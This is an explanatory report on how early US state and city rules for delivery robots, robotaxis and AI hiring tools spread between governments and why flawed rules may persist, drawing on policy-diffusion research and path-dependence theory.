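# How early state and city rules for delivery robots, robotaxis and AI hiring tools spread, and whether their flaws get corrected

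## What are these early rules, and what does it mean for one to spread or get stuck?

In 2011 Nevada became the first American state to authorise self-driving cars on public roads, according to Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving*. Since then, states and cities have also written the country's first rules for small robots that deliver groceries along the sidewalk and for software that helps employers decide whom to hire. The federal government has left most of this work to them. In October 2026, Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, still described cities and states as filling a federal void in the rules for autonomous vehicles.

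In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis compared the states to laboratories: one state tries something, the others watch, and what works spreads. This hopeful account is harder to apply to the first rules for a new technology, because legislators write them before anyone has much experience with it. Some of those rules will be wrong, and this report is about what happens to them, both in the places that wrote them and in the places that copied them.

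### The machines and the legal puzzles

A delivery robot is a wheeled box, often about the size of a picnic cooler, that carries a meal or groceries to a customer's door. It navigates with cameras and other sensors at roughly walking pace, and a remote operator can usually step in when it gets stuck. State laws tend to call it a personal delivery device (PDD). Traffic codes had no category for these robots, since vehicles may not drive on the sidewalk and pedestrians are human beings. Legislatures had to decide whether to treat them more like vehicles or pedestrians, and at what weight or speed that treatment should change.

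A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver. Most of today's commercial services run at Level 4 on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. The software does all the driving, but only within set limits of area, road type and weather. Outside those limits, the car must bring itself to a safe stop or hand control to a person. Traffic law places many duties on the driver, from holding a licence to paying speeding tickets, so it was unclear who should count as the driver of such a car. In 2019, the national conference that drafts uniform laws for the states offered one answer, which Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a study for the District of Columbia's transportation department. A company declares itself to the state as the "automated driving provider" for particular cars, and the law then treats the company as their driver,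 including for traffic tickets. No automated car can be registered without a provider.

An AI hiring tool scores or ranks job applicants. It might compare résumés with a job description, grade a recorded interview, or turn an online game into a number. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, but an applicant whom the software marks down may never learn that software was involved, and the employer, who has often bought the tool from a vendor, may not know how it works. The first rules therefore had to settle who checks the software. New York City's rule covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which it defines as software that scores or ranks candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. It required a bias audit, an independent calculation of how often the tool favours each sex and each race or ethnic group.

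### Who gets to write the rules

For cars, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, and states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers must certify that each car meets them before selling it. The agency also investigates defects and oversees recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and handle insurance and liability. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* "strongly encourages" states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems to the agency alone. This is only advice, and states have kept legislating.

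The split made sense while a car and its driver were separate, but when software is the driver, it is unclear exactly where one jurisdiction ends. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for federal tests of "behavioral competencies", meaning how an automated car behaves on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). State examiners do this testing for human drivers.

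A city has only the powers that its state's constitution and statutes give it. In this field, those usually cover the curb, permits for some commercial operations and street upkeep, and the state can take even those away. Preemption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rule. Buckley and colleagues found that a number of states had preempted local regulation of automated vehicles in order to have one system statewide. The federal government can also preempt state laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as covering state laws on the *development* of AI, so it would probably not affect a rule about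 where a robot may travel.

States and cities make almost all the rules for sidewalk robots. In hiring, federal civil rights law applies nationwide, and states and some cities add their own protections.

### Spreading

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choices influence another's. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, argues that political scientists largely agree on this idea but that diffusion remains difficult to measure. Scholars of the American states often say that diffusion occurs when a law in one state changes the likelihood that another state will adopt it, as in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). Governments can influence one another through learning, competition, emulation or coercion.

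Similar laws do not prove that diffusion occurred. The similarity itself is called convergence, and Knill (2005) cites an older definition of it as "the tendency of societies to grow more alike". Suppose two states each cap delivery robots at five miles an hour after a robot knocks down a pedestrian, and neither bill's sponsor has heard of the other bill. The laws have converged without diffusion. If the second sponsor instead learns that robot companies left the first state because of its cap, and she drops her bill, diffusion has occurred even though the two states have different laws.

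Meseguer and Gilardi (2009) point out in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* that diffusion does not always make policies converge, and that policies can also converge for other reasons. Neighbouring states that pass similar laws in quick succession can seem to have influenced one another, but neighbours also tend to have similar economies, climates and problems, and may have reacted separately to the same thing.

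Shared wording is better evidence than a map, but it can also mislead. A template is a statute, ordinance or model bill whose wording or structure later rules reuse. A model bill is draft legislation that a company, interest group or official body writes for legislatures to introduce. The uniform act with the "automated driving provider" is an official example. If two states have the same odd phrase in their robot laws, one may have copied the other, or both may have independently copied a company's draft. The second case is common enough to worry about. In a 2015 research summary on a London School of Economics blog, political scientists reported that on the two issues they had studied, state legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills and not from other states' experiments.

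Few governments copy a policy exactly. The changes that later adopters make are called reinvention, and they are one way a flaw can be removed as a policy spreads. Hays's *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations* traced the provisions of three kinds of state law (on reporting child abuse, compensating crime victims and funding campaigns publicly) and found that the amount of controversy around a policy affected how states rewrote it.

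In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray used cosine similarity to compare the bill texts of 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014. This method compares word counts, scoring two bills 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Legislatures with fewer professional resources copied more, most likely because they lacked money for staff. The scores measure shared language, not its quality, but they suggest where an unexamined mistake would spread most easily.

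Governments can also influence one another to abandon policies, which means repealing or replacing ones already in force. In the best-known test, *Failures*, Volden (2016) compared pairs of states' welfare-to-work programmes from 1997 to 2002. When both states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other state became much more likely to abandon it, especially if the two were ideologically similar and that state had a more professional legislature. So states can learn from one another's failures, but welfare offices regularly count the people in work and on the rolls, which makes failure visible to other states. Nobody keeps a comparable count for sidewalk robots or résumé software, so it would be rash to assume that the finding applies to them.

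### Getting stuck

A rule is locked in when it lasts because it is hard to change, even though a legislature starting afresh would choose a different one. Changing it may take scarce legislative time or a fight with companies that have arranged their business around it. A rule's age alone doesn't show that it is locked in, since a nine-year-old weight limit for robots may have lasted because everyone still thinks it sensible.

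The definition relies on a hypothetical legislature starting afresh, and the closest real comparison is the states that adopt later. If state after state passes a robot law without a particular clause, while the early states all keep it, it is reasonable to suspect lock-in. This isn't certain, since the later states may have different politics or different sidewalks.

### What counts as a flaw

A rule is flawed if it fails at least one of three tests.

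The simplest test of a rule is whether it achieves its own purpose. If a city requires bias audits so that job applicants can find out about discriminatory software, and hardly any employer publishes one, the rule has failed that test, regardless of whether audits are a good idea.

A rule may also omit a harm that its drafters could have foreseen. A likely example is robotaxis getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances. In July 2026 San Francisco leaders backed a federal bill on this problem, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026), and Morrison called the interference unacceptable. Whether legislators could have foreseen it depends on when they wrote the rule. The first state laws dealt mostly with small numbers of test cars, so it seems harsh to blame their drafters for not anticipating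 a driverless fleet at the scene of a fire. Legislators who wrote rules for full commercial service had less excuse. Not every machine failure is a flaw in the law. Cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, even though traffic law already requires it, and the rule is at fault there only if it leaves the police with nobody to penalise.

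Other rules have become outdated as the technology changed. Federal standards still require a manual brake pedal, which is useless in a car that no human will drive, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for such cars. Morrison wants to do the same with mirrors. He would keep the performance a standard requires, such as stopping, and remove the requirement for specific equipment.

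People apply these tests very differently, often because they disagree about what the rule was for. Buckley and colleagues list six states, including New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, that required an operator inside an automated vehicle around June 2023. To a robotaxi company, the technology has clearly made this requirement outdated. But keeping a person in the seat may be the whole purpose for a drivers' union, and the Teamsters have backed state bills to keep a human aboard heavy trucks. The dispute has intensified as driverless trucks have moved from testing into service, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes the public pushback and lawsuits.

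Disability advocates disagree about automated cars. The president of the National Federation of the Blind supports them, along with a bill that would let disabled people ride in them without a driver's licence, because they promise many blind people independence. But a wheelchair user gains nothing from a robotaxi with no ramp, and other advocates worry about how these vehicles behave around blind pedestrians. Cities are mostly concerned with blocked curbs, congestion and passengers lost from buses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), industry presents automation as a near-term safety gain for drivers, while safety groups see the potential but want more testing and stricter evaluation first. Calling a rule flawed therefore means taking a position on whose complaint counts, so any account of a rule's flaws has to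 say who is complaining.

Once a rule has a flaw that someone can point to, five things can happen to it:

1. It persists. The flaw stays in the original and, often, in the copies.
2. The government that wrote it amends it at home.
3. Only later adopters improve it. They leave out or repair the bad clause, and people in the pioneering state go on living under the first draft.
4. The government replaces it with a different kind of rule, sometimes before the old one has taken effect.
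5. A higher government overrides it. A state can wipe out a city's rule in this way, and Congress a state's, whether or not the rule was the flawed one.

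## Why does one government copy another, and how can researchers tell?

A government's reason for copying a law affects whether it also copies the law's flaws. A legislature that copies a robot law because it worked elsewhere has presumably looked at how it worked, and may have spotted a bad clause. It has less reason to look if it copies the law because a respected state passed it, or because a robot company might otherwise go next door. Nobody can observe these motives directly, so political scientists mostly infer them from the order in which governments adopted the laws, where they did so, and how the laws are worded.

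Researchers often write that a city "learns" or "competes". *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) explains that this is shorthand for what mayors, council members and officials do.

### Four reasons to copy

Learning means responding to the results of another government's policy. Shipan and Volden compare it to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it. Results take months or years to appear, so adoptions driven by learning should come some time after the first one. Learning should also keep having an effect for years, because evidence stays relevant. The distance between governments should matter little. When a policy fails somewhere, governments that are watching should hold back, leave out the part that failed, or repeal their own version.

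Learning can still spread bad policy. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, point out that policymakers rely on prominent examples, mostly successes, and on widely adopted policies. These are a biased sample of everything governments have tried. Policymakers' existing opinions also affect what they conclude from evidence. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, illustrates this with three policymakers considering a tax cut. One is quite sure that cuts reduce revenue, one is confident that they increase it, and one has no firm view. All three then see the same ten pieces of evidence, which point to higher revenue, and interpret them reasonably. The first still thinks that cuts reduce revenue, but by less, and the third now leans weakly towards cutting.

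Politicians also learn from each other which policies win votes. Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that they pay as much attention to a policy's effect on re-election as to its effect on the problem, so a popular policy can spread even if it solves nothing. Their example is the burqa ban in Ticino, an Italian-speaking Swiss canton where almost the only people who wore burqas were rich tourists from the Middle East. In a referendum, 65.4% of voters approved the ban. Politicians in other cantons quickly proposed the same thing, although they don't usually follow Ticino. They could learn from the vote that a ban was popular, but not what it would achieve. In the same way, a state legislator who sees a colleague elsewhere praised for welcoming delivery robots learns that the policy can win praise before any robots are in use.

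Governments compete by changing their rules to attract or keep firms, residents or revenue. A government's adoptions should follow those of its rivals, which are often its neighbours, and the pressure should last as long as the rival's policy does. Competition can slow a policy as well as speed it up. For example, a city may hesitate to restrict smoking in restaurants while diners can drive to the next town. A competing government responds to the risk of a company leaving, but an injured pedestrian affects its decision only if the injury also loses the city business or votes. Competition can therefore spread rules that are good for firms and bad for other people. It can also raise standards. Car makers adopted California's strict emission standards because they did not want to lose the Californian market.

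Governments may even compete for people or companies that would not move. Since the 1980s almost all Swiss cantons have abolished or sharply cut their inheritance taxes, and supporters in cantonal parliaments argued mainly that other cantons were competing for the same taxpayers. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe a study by the economists Brülhart and Parchet, who found no sign that rich elderly people considered the tax when deciding where to live. If lawmakers loosen a robot rule for fear of losing a company, researchers can conclude that competition influenced them, but not that the company would have left.

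Emulation means adopting a policy because of who already has it. Shipan and Volden, who call it imitation, compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. A government that isn't waiting for results should follow the leader quickly or not at all, and the leaders tend to be larger, richer and more cosmopolitan places. But timing is an ambiguous clue, because some very late adoptions may be emulation too. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2015) notes that as a policy gains acceptance, the burden of proof shifts from its supporters to its opponents.

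Results play no part in emulation, so little stops a flaw from spreading until it damages the leader's reputation. Emulators may also adopt a policy in name only. In 2009, for example, Ghana adopted inflation targeting, a highly respected monetary policy, with a loose target of 7 to 9 per cent. According to Gilardi and Wasserfallen, prices rose by more than 19 per cent that year.

Coercion requires a more powerful government. The threat of losing federal highway money, for example, pushed American states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages. When a threat like this drives adoption, researchers should see adoptions cluster soon after it. When a state preempts its cities by barring them from making their own rules, local adoptions stop. The tobacco industry sought state preemption to avoid strict local smoking rules. When North Carolina passed such a law, it gave local governments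 three months to adopt their own rules first. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before. Coercion spreads bad policy whenever the higher government is wrong, and preemption also removes the local experiments that might have exposed the mistake. Maggetti and Gilardi don't count coercion as diffusion, because they define diffusion as having no central coordinating actor.

### The yearly chance of adoption

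Most statistical work on diffusion uses event history analysis, which estimates how likely a government is to adopt a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. Suppose 50 states could pass a robot law and 2 do so in the first year. The chance that year is 2 in 50, or 4%. The second year's calculation leaves out those two states, so if 6 of the remaining 48 pass the law, the chance is 12.5%.

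The researcher builds a table with one row for each government in each year until it adopts, and fits an equation to it:

ln [ h / (1 − h) ] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here h is the yearly chance of adoption, and h / (1 − h) is the odds. Each x is a factor that might affect adoption, such as the government's population or the share of its neighbours that already have the law. Each b is a weight estimated from the data. Raising an x by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b, so a weight of 0.4 raises the odds by 49%.

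Shipan and Volden used this method on the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. They followed three kinds of antismoking rule from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and measures to keep cigarettes from young people, such as fines for selling to minors. Their data had more than 32,000 rows, each covering one city, one year and one kind of rule. On average, a city without one of these rules had a 1.5% chance of adopting it in a given year.

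They then looked for a separate measure of each mechanism:

| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in the odds of adoption, each mechanism tested alone | Difference by city size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in places that already had the rule | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points | Each extra point adds 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and 4.7% in a city of 500,000 |
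| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lacked the rule, divided by the city's own population | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation | With one neighbour of equal size that lacks the rule, 4.2% lower in a city of 50,000; no effect at 147,000 |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the same state already had the rule | About three times as high | 59% higher in a city of 50,000 and 34% higher at 500,000; no effect at about 1.2 million |
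| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether the state barred local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with preemption | No clear difference |

If a town sits beside a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the competition measure is 5 for the town and 0.2 for the city, because the town has far more customers to lose. Shipan and Volden chose a ten-mile radius because studies of restaurants suggest that few diners will travel further.

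These are changes in odds, so when adoption is rare, their effects are smaller than they may seem. For a city with the average 1.5% chance of adopting, a 49% rise in the odds increases that chance to about 2.2%, and a threefold rise increases it to about 4.4%. Preemption lowers the 1.5% chance to less than 0.1%.

The four measures overlap, so Shipan and Volden next put them all into one equation. The coefficients fell by about a fifth for learning, a quarter for competition and more than half for emulation, while the one for coercion hardly changed. Much of what had looked like emulation was therefore probably learning, partly from the same bigger neighbour. With the other three accounted for, emulation still raised the odds of adoption by about 58%.

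They also tested how long the effects lasted by replacing each measure with its value from two years earlier. The effect of the bigger neighbour shrank by almost half and became hard to distinguish from zero, while the effects of learning and competition shrank by less than a quarter. This fits the theory that a government either imitates a leader promptly or moves on, and gives some reason to think the measures capture different things.

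Small cities imitated others more, worried more about neighbours and learned less from other cities. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference in learning to big cities' larger, more professional governments. If the same holds for robot rules, a flawed ordinance in a big city would be most dangerous to the smaller cities around it, which would copy it soonest and with the least scrutiny. The study includes no cities under 50,000 people, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds in smaller ones.

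Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is weak because it records how many people lived under a rule but not whether the rule worked. They defend it by arguing that cities rarely repealed antismoking rules and that public health research found the rules effective, so as more cities tried them, there was more evidence of success to learn from. They concede that without such evidence it would be hard to tell what cities were learning. Delivery robot rules lack that evidence, so a count of earlier adopters would not distinguish learning from copying whatever is popular.

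### Do the four categories hold up?

Shipan and Volden accept that real cases are less tidy than their four types. When a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, that one event gives a council a chance to learn, a reason to think about customers and an example to imitate.

Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, think the problem lies in the four categories. Researchers drew them from ideas in different fields, so each covers several things. Learning may mean that an individual updates her beliefs on new evidence, or that a community of experts comes to a shared view. Competition refers to cases where one government's policy affects how well another's works, but governments sometimes respond by agreeing on a joint standard instead of competing. Coercion covers both a powerful country that imposes its preferences and a union with entry conditions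 that candidates accept by law. Emulation has become a catch-all for everything involving ideas of what is proper.

Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and found that researchers used different indicators for the same mechanism and the same indicators for different mechanisms. Geographic closeness was the most problematic indicator, since neighbours may learn from each other, compete with each other or share a culture. Maggetti and Gilardi propose that, at a minimum, a measure of learning should include how well the policy did elsewhere, a measure of competition should identify the actual rivals, and a measure of emulation should show how adoption by others makes a policy seem more appropriate.

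Blatter and colleagues go further and replace the four types with another four, named after what drives the people involved: interests, rights, ideology or recognition. These types are clearer in theory but still hard to tell apart in practice. A senator who sponsors a robot bill may want both jobs for her district and a modern image for her state, and the adoption date will be the same whichever motive matters more. The older four lead to different predictions about what happens when a rule goes wrong, so they are more useful for following flawed rules.

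### Nearness and party

The largest recent study, DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects including education, guns, voting and taxes. It also uses event history analysis, with a measure for comparing different kinds of similarity on one scale.

For a state that has not adopted a policy, the researchers take the 15 nearest states, roughly a third of the other 47 in their data, which leave out Alaska and Hawaii. Suppose 16 other states have adopted the policy. If adoption were random, about 5 of the 16 would be among the nearest 15. The score is the probability of getting fewer nearby adopters than the actual number by chance, minus the probability of getting more. With 5 nearby adopters, the two probabilities are almost equal and the score is 0.01. With 10, the score is 0.998. The score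 runs from −1, where nearby states have avoided the policy, to +1, where they have adopted it. The researchers calculate the same score using states with similar populations and economies, states with similar votes for president, and states where the same party controls the government.

Until 2000, nearness was the best predictor of adoption. It still matters, with a weight of 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s, but political similarity now has more weight. The weight on similar presidential voting rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2010s. The weight on party control, erratic in earlier decades, reached 0.64 in the 2010s for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. In that decade, a score of 1 rather than 0 went with odds of adoption about 1.5 times as high for nearness and about 1.9 times as high for party control. States with divided governments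 did not follow other divided states.

This might only mean that voters in Republican and Democratic states now differ more in what they want. To check, DellaVigna and Kim added surveys of voters' opinions and data on migration between states. The weight on nearness fell by over a third, but the weight on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55 for the 2000s and 2010s together. They also looked at states where one party had just gained full control. Over the next four years, those states became about two percentage points more likely to adopt policies that leaned toward that party, relative to policies that leaned the other way. There was no such effect before 1990. This second test is better evidence that party control itself matters, because DellaVigna and Kim treat most of their other results as descriptive, not causal.

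An imaginary policy that begins in California illustrates the change. With 1990s weights, it spreads mainly through the West. With 2010s weights, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

This finding may not carry over to robots and hiring software, because it averages 602 policies on very different subjects. Bans on employers asking applicants about their past salary, which are close to rules on hiring software, spread along both geographic and political lines. But a law that lets a cooler-sized robot use the sidewalk may not divide the parties at all. The data are also of limited use for studying flawed rules, because they record whether and when a state adopted a policy but not its text or any later repeal. The main analysis drops policies with fewer than five adopters, so it would miss a rule that one city invented and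 two states copied.

### Pairs of governments

Event history analysis examines one government at a time and summarises all the others in a few numbers, while dyadic analysis examines governments in pairs. Each row of dyadic data contains a government that might copy and one it might copy. Researchers can therefore include facts about the second government's experience, which they need to test whether the first learned from it. In 2006 Volden used this method to show that states were more likely to adopt children's health insurance policies that had succeeded in other states, and other researchers have since applied it to autonomous vehicle laws.

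Gilardi studied cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries by comparing the countries in pairs. There are 306 pairs in each year, because he counted France copying Germany separately from Germany copying France. He coded a pair as 1 if the first country cut benefits that year and the second had done so during its previous completed electoral term, and as 0 otherwise. He then asked whether 1s were more common when unemployment had fallen in the second country, or when its governing party had gained votes.

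Unemployment and election results in the other country made no difference on average, but both mattered once he separated governments by party. A government entirely of the left was about seven percentage points more likely to follow a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country. A government entirely of the right was about four points more likely to follow if the governing party there had done well at the polls. It showed no visible response to unemployment, perhaps because it already believed in cuts. This is the best support in this literature for the argument that politicians learn how policies affect votes. It also helps explain why earlier researchers found so little learning, since they had looked at all governments together and usually only at policy results.

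A 1 means only that copying was possible, since the first country may never have looked at the second. If the second country has not cut benefits, the first cannot copy it, and leaving such pairs in the data adds thousands of uninformative zeros. Gilardi removed them, cutting the data from 6,409 rows to 3,332. The rows also depend on one another, because France–Germany and France–Italy, for example, both contain France. Earlier researchers had often ignored this, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Gilardi dealt with it by giving each country and each year its own baseline.

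### Comparing the wording

Two states that adopt "a robot law" in the same year may have adopted very different laws. To see this, researchers compare the texts. The simplest method is the cosine similarity that Hansen, Jansa and Gray used on state bills, and a small example shows what it can detect. Take two invented clauses:

- Clause A: *A robot must not exceed ten miles per hour on a sidewalk.*
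- Clause B: *A robot must not exceed six miles per hour on a sidewalk.*

The method turns each clause into a list of word counts and applies this formula, in which aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i occurs in each clause:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )

1. Multiply the two counts for each word and add up the results. "A" occurs twice in both clauses, which gives 4. Nine other words occur once in both, which gives 9. "Ten" and "six" each occur in only one clause and give 0. The total is 13.
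2. For each clause, square the counts, add them up and take the square root. Both clauses have one word that occurs twice and ten that occur once, so both give √(4 + 10) = √14.
3. Divide 13 by √14 × √14, which is 14. The similarity is 0.93.

A third clause, *Sidewalk devices may travel no faster than six mph*, shares only the words "sidewalk" and "six" with clause B, so their similarity is 2 / (√14 × √9), or 0.18. These two clauses set the same speed limit, yet A and B, which set different limits, score 0.93. The score is a reasonable sign that A and B come from one template, but a poor guide to whether two laws do the same thing. It also ignores word order, so "Robots must yield to pedestrians" and "pedestrians must yield to robots" score a perfect 1.

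*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compares texts using a method that takes word order into account, which biologists designed to match genetic sequences. It looks for the best matching stretch in two texts, adding points for words that match and subtracting points for words that differ or are missing. For example, it can line up bills from Alaska and North Carolina that each add a section about a "compact for a balanced budget", even though the article numbers differ.

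Much of the matching text in that example is routine legal wording, such as "is amended by adding". Any two legislatures may use such phrases without knowing of each other's bills, so researchers have to discount them. Linder and colleagues worked with about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, too many to compare every pair, so they compared each bill only with the 500 that a search engine ranked most similar. They checked the results against lists of equivalent bills kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures and found that the listed bills did share a lot of text. Their collection includes bills that never passed, which are valuable for studying diffusion because a failed bill can still show which template a legislator was using.

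Shared text doesn't show why a legislator chose it. A legislator may submit another state's bill word for word after studying its results there, or without reading it at all.

### Independent invention, and small numbers

A more basic objection is that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a mathematical model in which governments choose policies over two periods. They know where each policy stands ideologically, but not how well a new one will work. In the first version a government can learn only from its own experience, and in the second it can also learn from other governments. The two versions produce very similar patterns.

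States with similar politics will find the same experiments attractive and keep the ones that work, so adoptions will cluster among like-minded states and successful policies will become common even if no state looks at what the others are doing. Researchers can still test for learning, because the patterns with and without it differ in places. For instance, a government that can watch others has a reason to wait and let someone else take the risk. Gilardi thinks that Volden and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the evidence for learning, but he agrees that earlier studies had not given compelling support for it.

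A lobbyist who visits one state capital after another can produce the same pattern, as DellaVigna and Kim note. But if a delivery-robot company's lobbyist persuades legislators by telling them that the state next door has already passed the bill, the neighbour has influenced them too.

Statistics will not settle such questions for robots and robotaxis, because there are too few laws. Suppose that 25 states adopt a robot law over ten years, 15 when a neighbour already had one and 10 when no neighbour did, and that states spent equally long in each situation. Adoption then looks 1.5 times as likely with an adopting neighbour. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 times, so the data would fit a neighbour effect that cuts adoption by a third or one that triples it. With the same proportions and 500 adoptions, roughly the number Shipan and Volden had, the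 interval would be about 1.25 to 1.8. Controlling for party, population and climate would leave even less information for estimating the effect of neighbours.

Even a few dozen adoptions over a decade can rule out some explanations. A state that passes a robot law a few months after the first one cannot have learned from its results, because there were hardly any, although it may have learned that the bill was easy to pass. If the same rare phrase appears in ten statutes, it is very unlikely that all ten were written independently. If later states drop a clause after a well-publicised accident, that suggests learning, and if they drop it after a company complains, competition is more likely. If they keep it after both, emulation or inattention becomes more plausible.

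To go further, researchers need to know who supplied the draft of each bill, which states the witnesses mentioned, and which bills died and why. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019) make a similar case for looking beyond adoptions in *The politics of policy diffusion*, because the politics is hard to see in a list of who passed what. Only a handful of rules cover hiring software, too few for regression, so the evidence has to come from drafts, dates and testimony.

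## What could keep a flawed early rule in place?

A legislature can amend its robot law at any time, so a flawed law lasts only if change is difficult or the legislature sees no need for it. Economists who study technology have a theory of how poor choices survive, and other scholars have applied it to politics and contracts.

### Choices that reinforce themselves

The theory starts from increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable to the next user as more people choose it. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that adopters can then settle on the worse of two technologies. In his example, the first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, and the first to adopt technology B gets 4. Every ten further adopters add 1 to the payoff from A and 3 to the payoff from B. With 100 users, the payoff would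 be 34 from B and only 20 from A. But nobody starts using B, because each newcomer compares a payoff of at least 10 with a payoff of 4.

Sometimes chance decides which option gets ahead. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Early draws strongly affect the final mix and late ones hardly change it, so one urn may end up almost entirely red and another evenly mixed. Pierson calls a process path dependent when each step makes another step in the same direction more likely.

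The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the keyboard's inventor rearranged the keys around 1870 to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other mechanisms had solved that problem, but schools were teaching touch typing on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David warned that this one case could not show how common such outcomes are.

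Pierson argues that early choices are especially hard to reverse in politics. Customers can leave a firm with a bad product for a rival, but residents can't easily switch legislatures. Judging whether a policy is working is also harder than judging whether a firm is making money. Politicians look to the next election, and the costs of a change usually come before its benefits. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's distant deficits, which he called "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers also often design rules to be hard to overturn, because their opponents may soon be in power.

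Pierson was thinking of large structures, such as party systems and national economies. He accepts that ordinary policies are easier to change than constitutions. Far fewer people and institutions depend on a short robot statute than on a pension system.

Standard contract terms are a closer comparison, since lawyers copy them from one document to the next. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, describe how a firm can benefit from both the past and future use of a common term. If a term has been widely used, others have found the drafting errors and courts have ruled on its meaning. If it stays in wide use, lawyers and investors will remain familiar with it and courts will keep interpreting it. These benefits can keep a term in use after business conditions have made it obsolete, or even if it was poor from the start. They can also lead every firm to use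 the same term when some would do better with another. Kahan and Klausner present this as a hypothesis that needs testing, although they had found standard bond terms that worked badly.

### Six causes that could apply to statutes

A flawed rule can survive because replacing it takes work. Somebody has to draft a new bill, find a sponsor and get it through committees and two chambers. Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Law as a Byproduct*, argue that public lawmakers have too little incentive to improve the law. Private groups could draft better statutes, but they lose their intellectual property in the text once a legislature enacts it. Much private lawmaking is therefore a by-product of other business, and a replacement draft for a robot rule may well come from a company that also wants other changes.

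Fear of blame may also keep a flawed rule in place. Kahan and Klausner suggest that a lawyer's reputation suffers less when a standard clause fails than when the lawyer's own clause does. A bill's sponsor may likewise expect less blame if a copied rule fails than if a new one does.

*Products built around the old definitions.* If a statute defines a delivery robot as a machine below a certain weight, companies will design machines to fit. That gives them a financial stake in the definition, much as years of practice gave typists a stake in QWERTY. This should protect lax rules more than strict ones, because lowering a weight limit could make a whole fleet illegal, while raising it leaves every existing robot legal.

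Groups that gain from a flawed rule may defend it. A company whose robots meet a strict standard may want to keep it because it shuts out rivals. Firms that sell a service the law requires, such as bias audits, also have an interest in keeping the requirement. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes how groups with a stake in a technology form around it and obstruct later efforts to control it. Some may also persuade a state to preempt its cities' rules.

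Shared vocabulary could help keep a flawed rule in place. Once several states use a phrase such as "automated driving provider", a lawyer who has learned it in one state can work with it in another, and a court can look at how courts elsewhere have read it. Existing text also becomes the starting point for argument. According to Buccola and Hoffman's *Precedent Terms*, negotiators in deals between sophisticated parties treat recent contracts as the baseline and contest departures from it. Similarly, legislators would have to justify changing a familiar definition but not keeping it.

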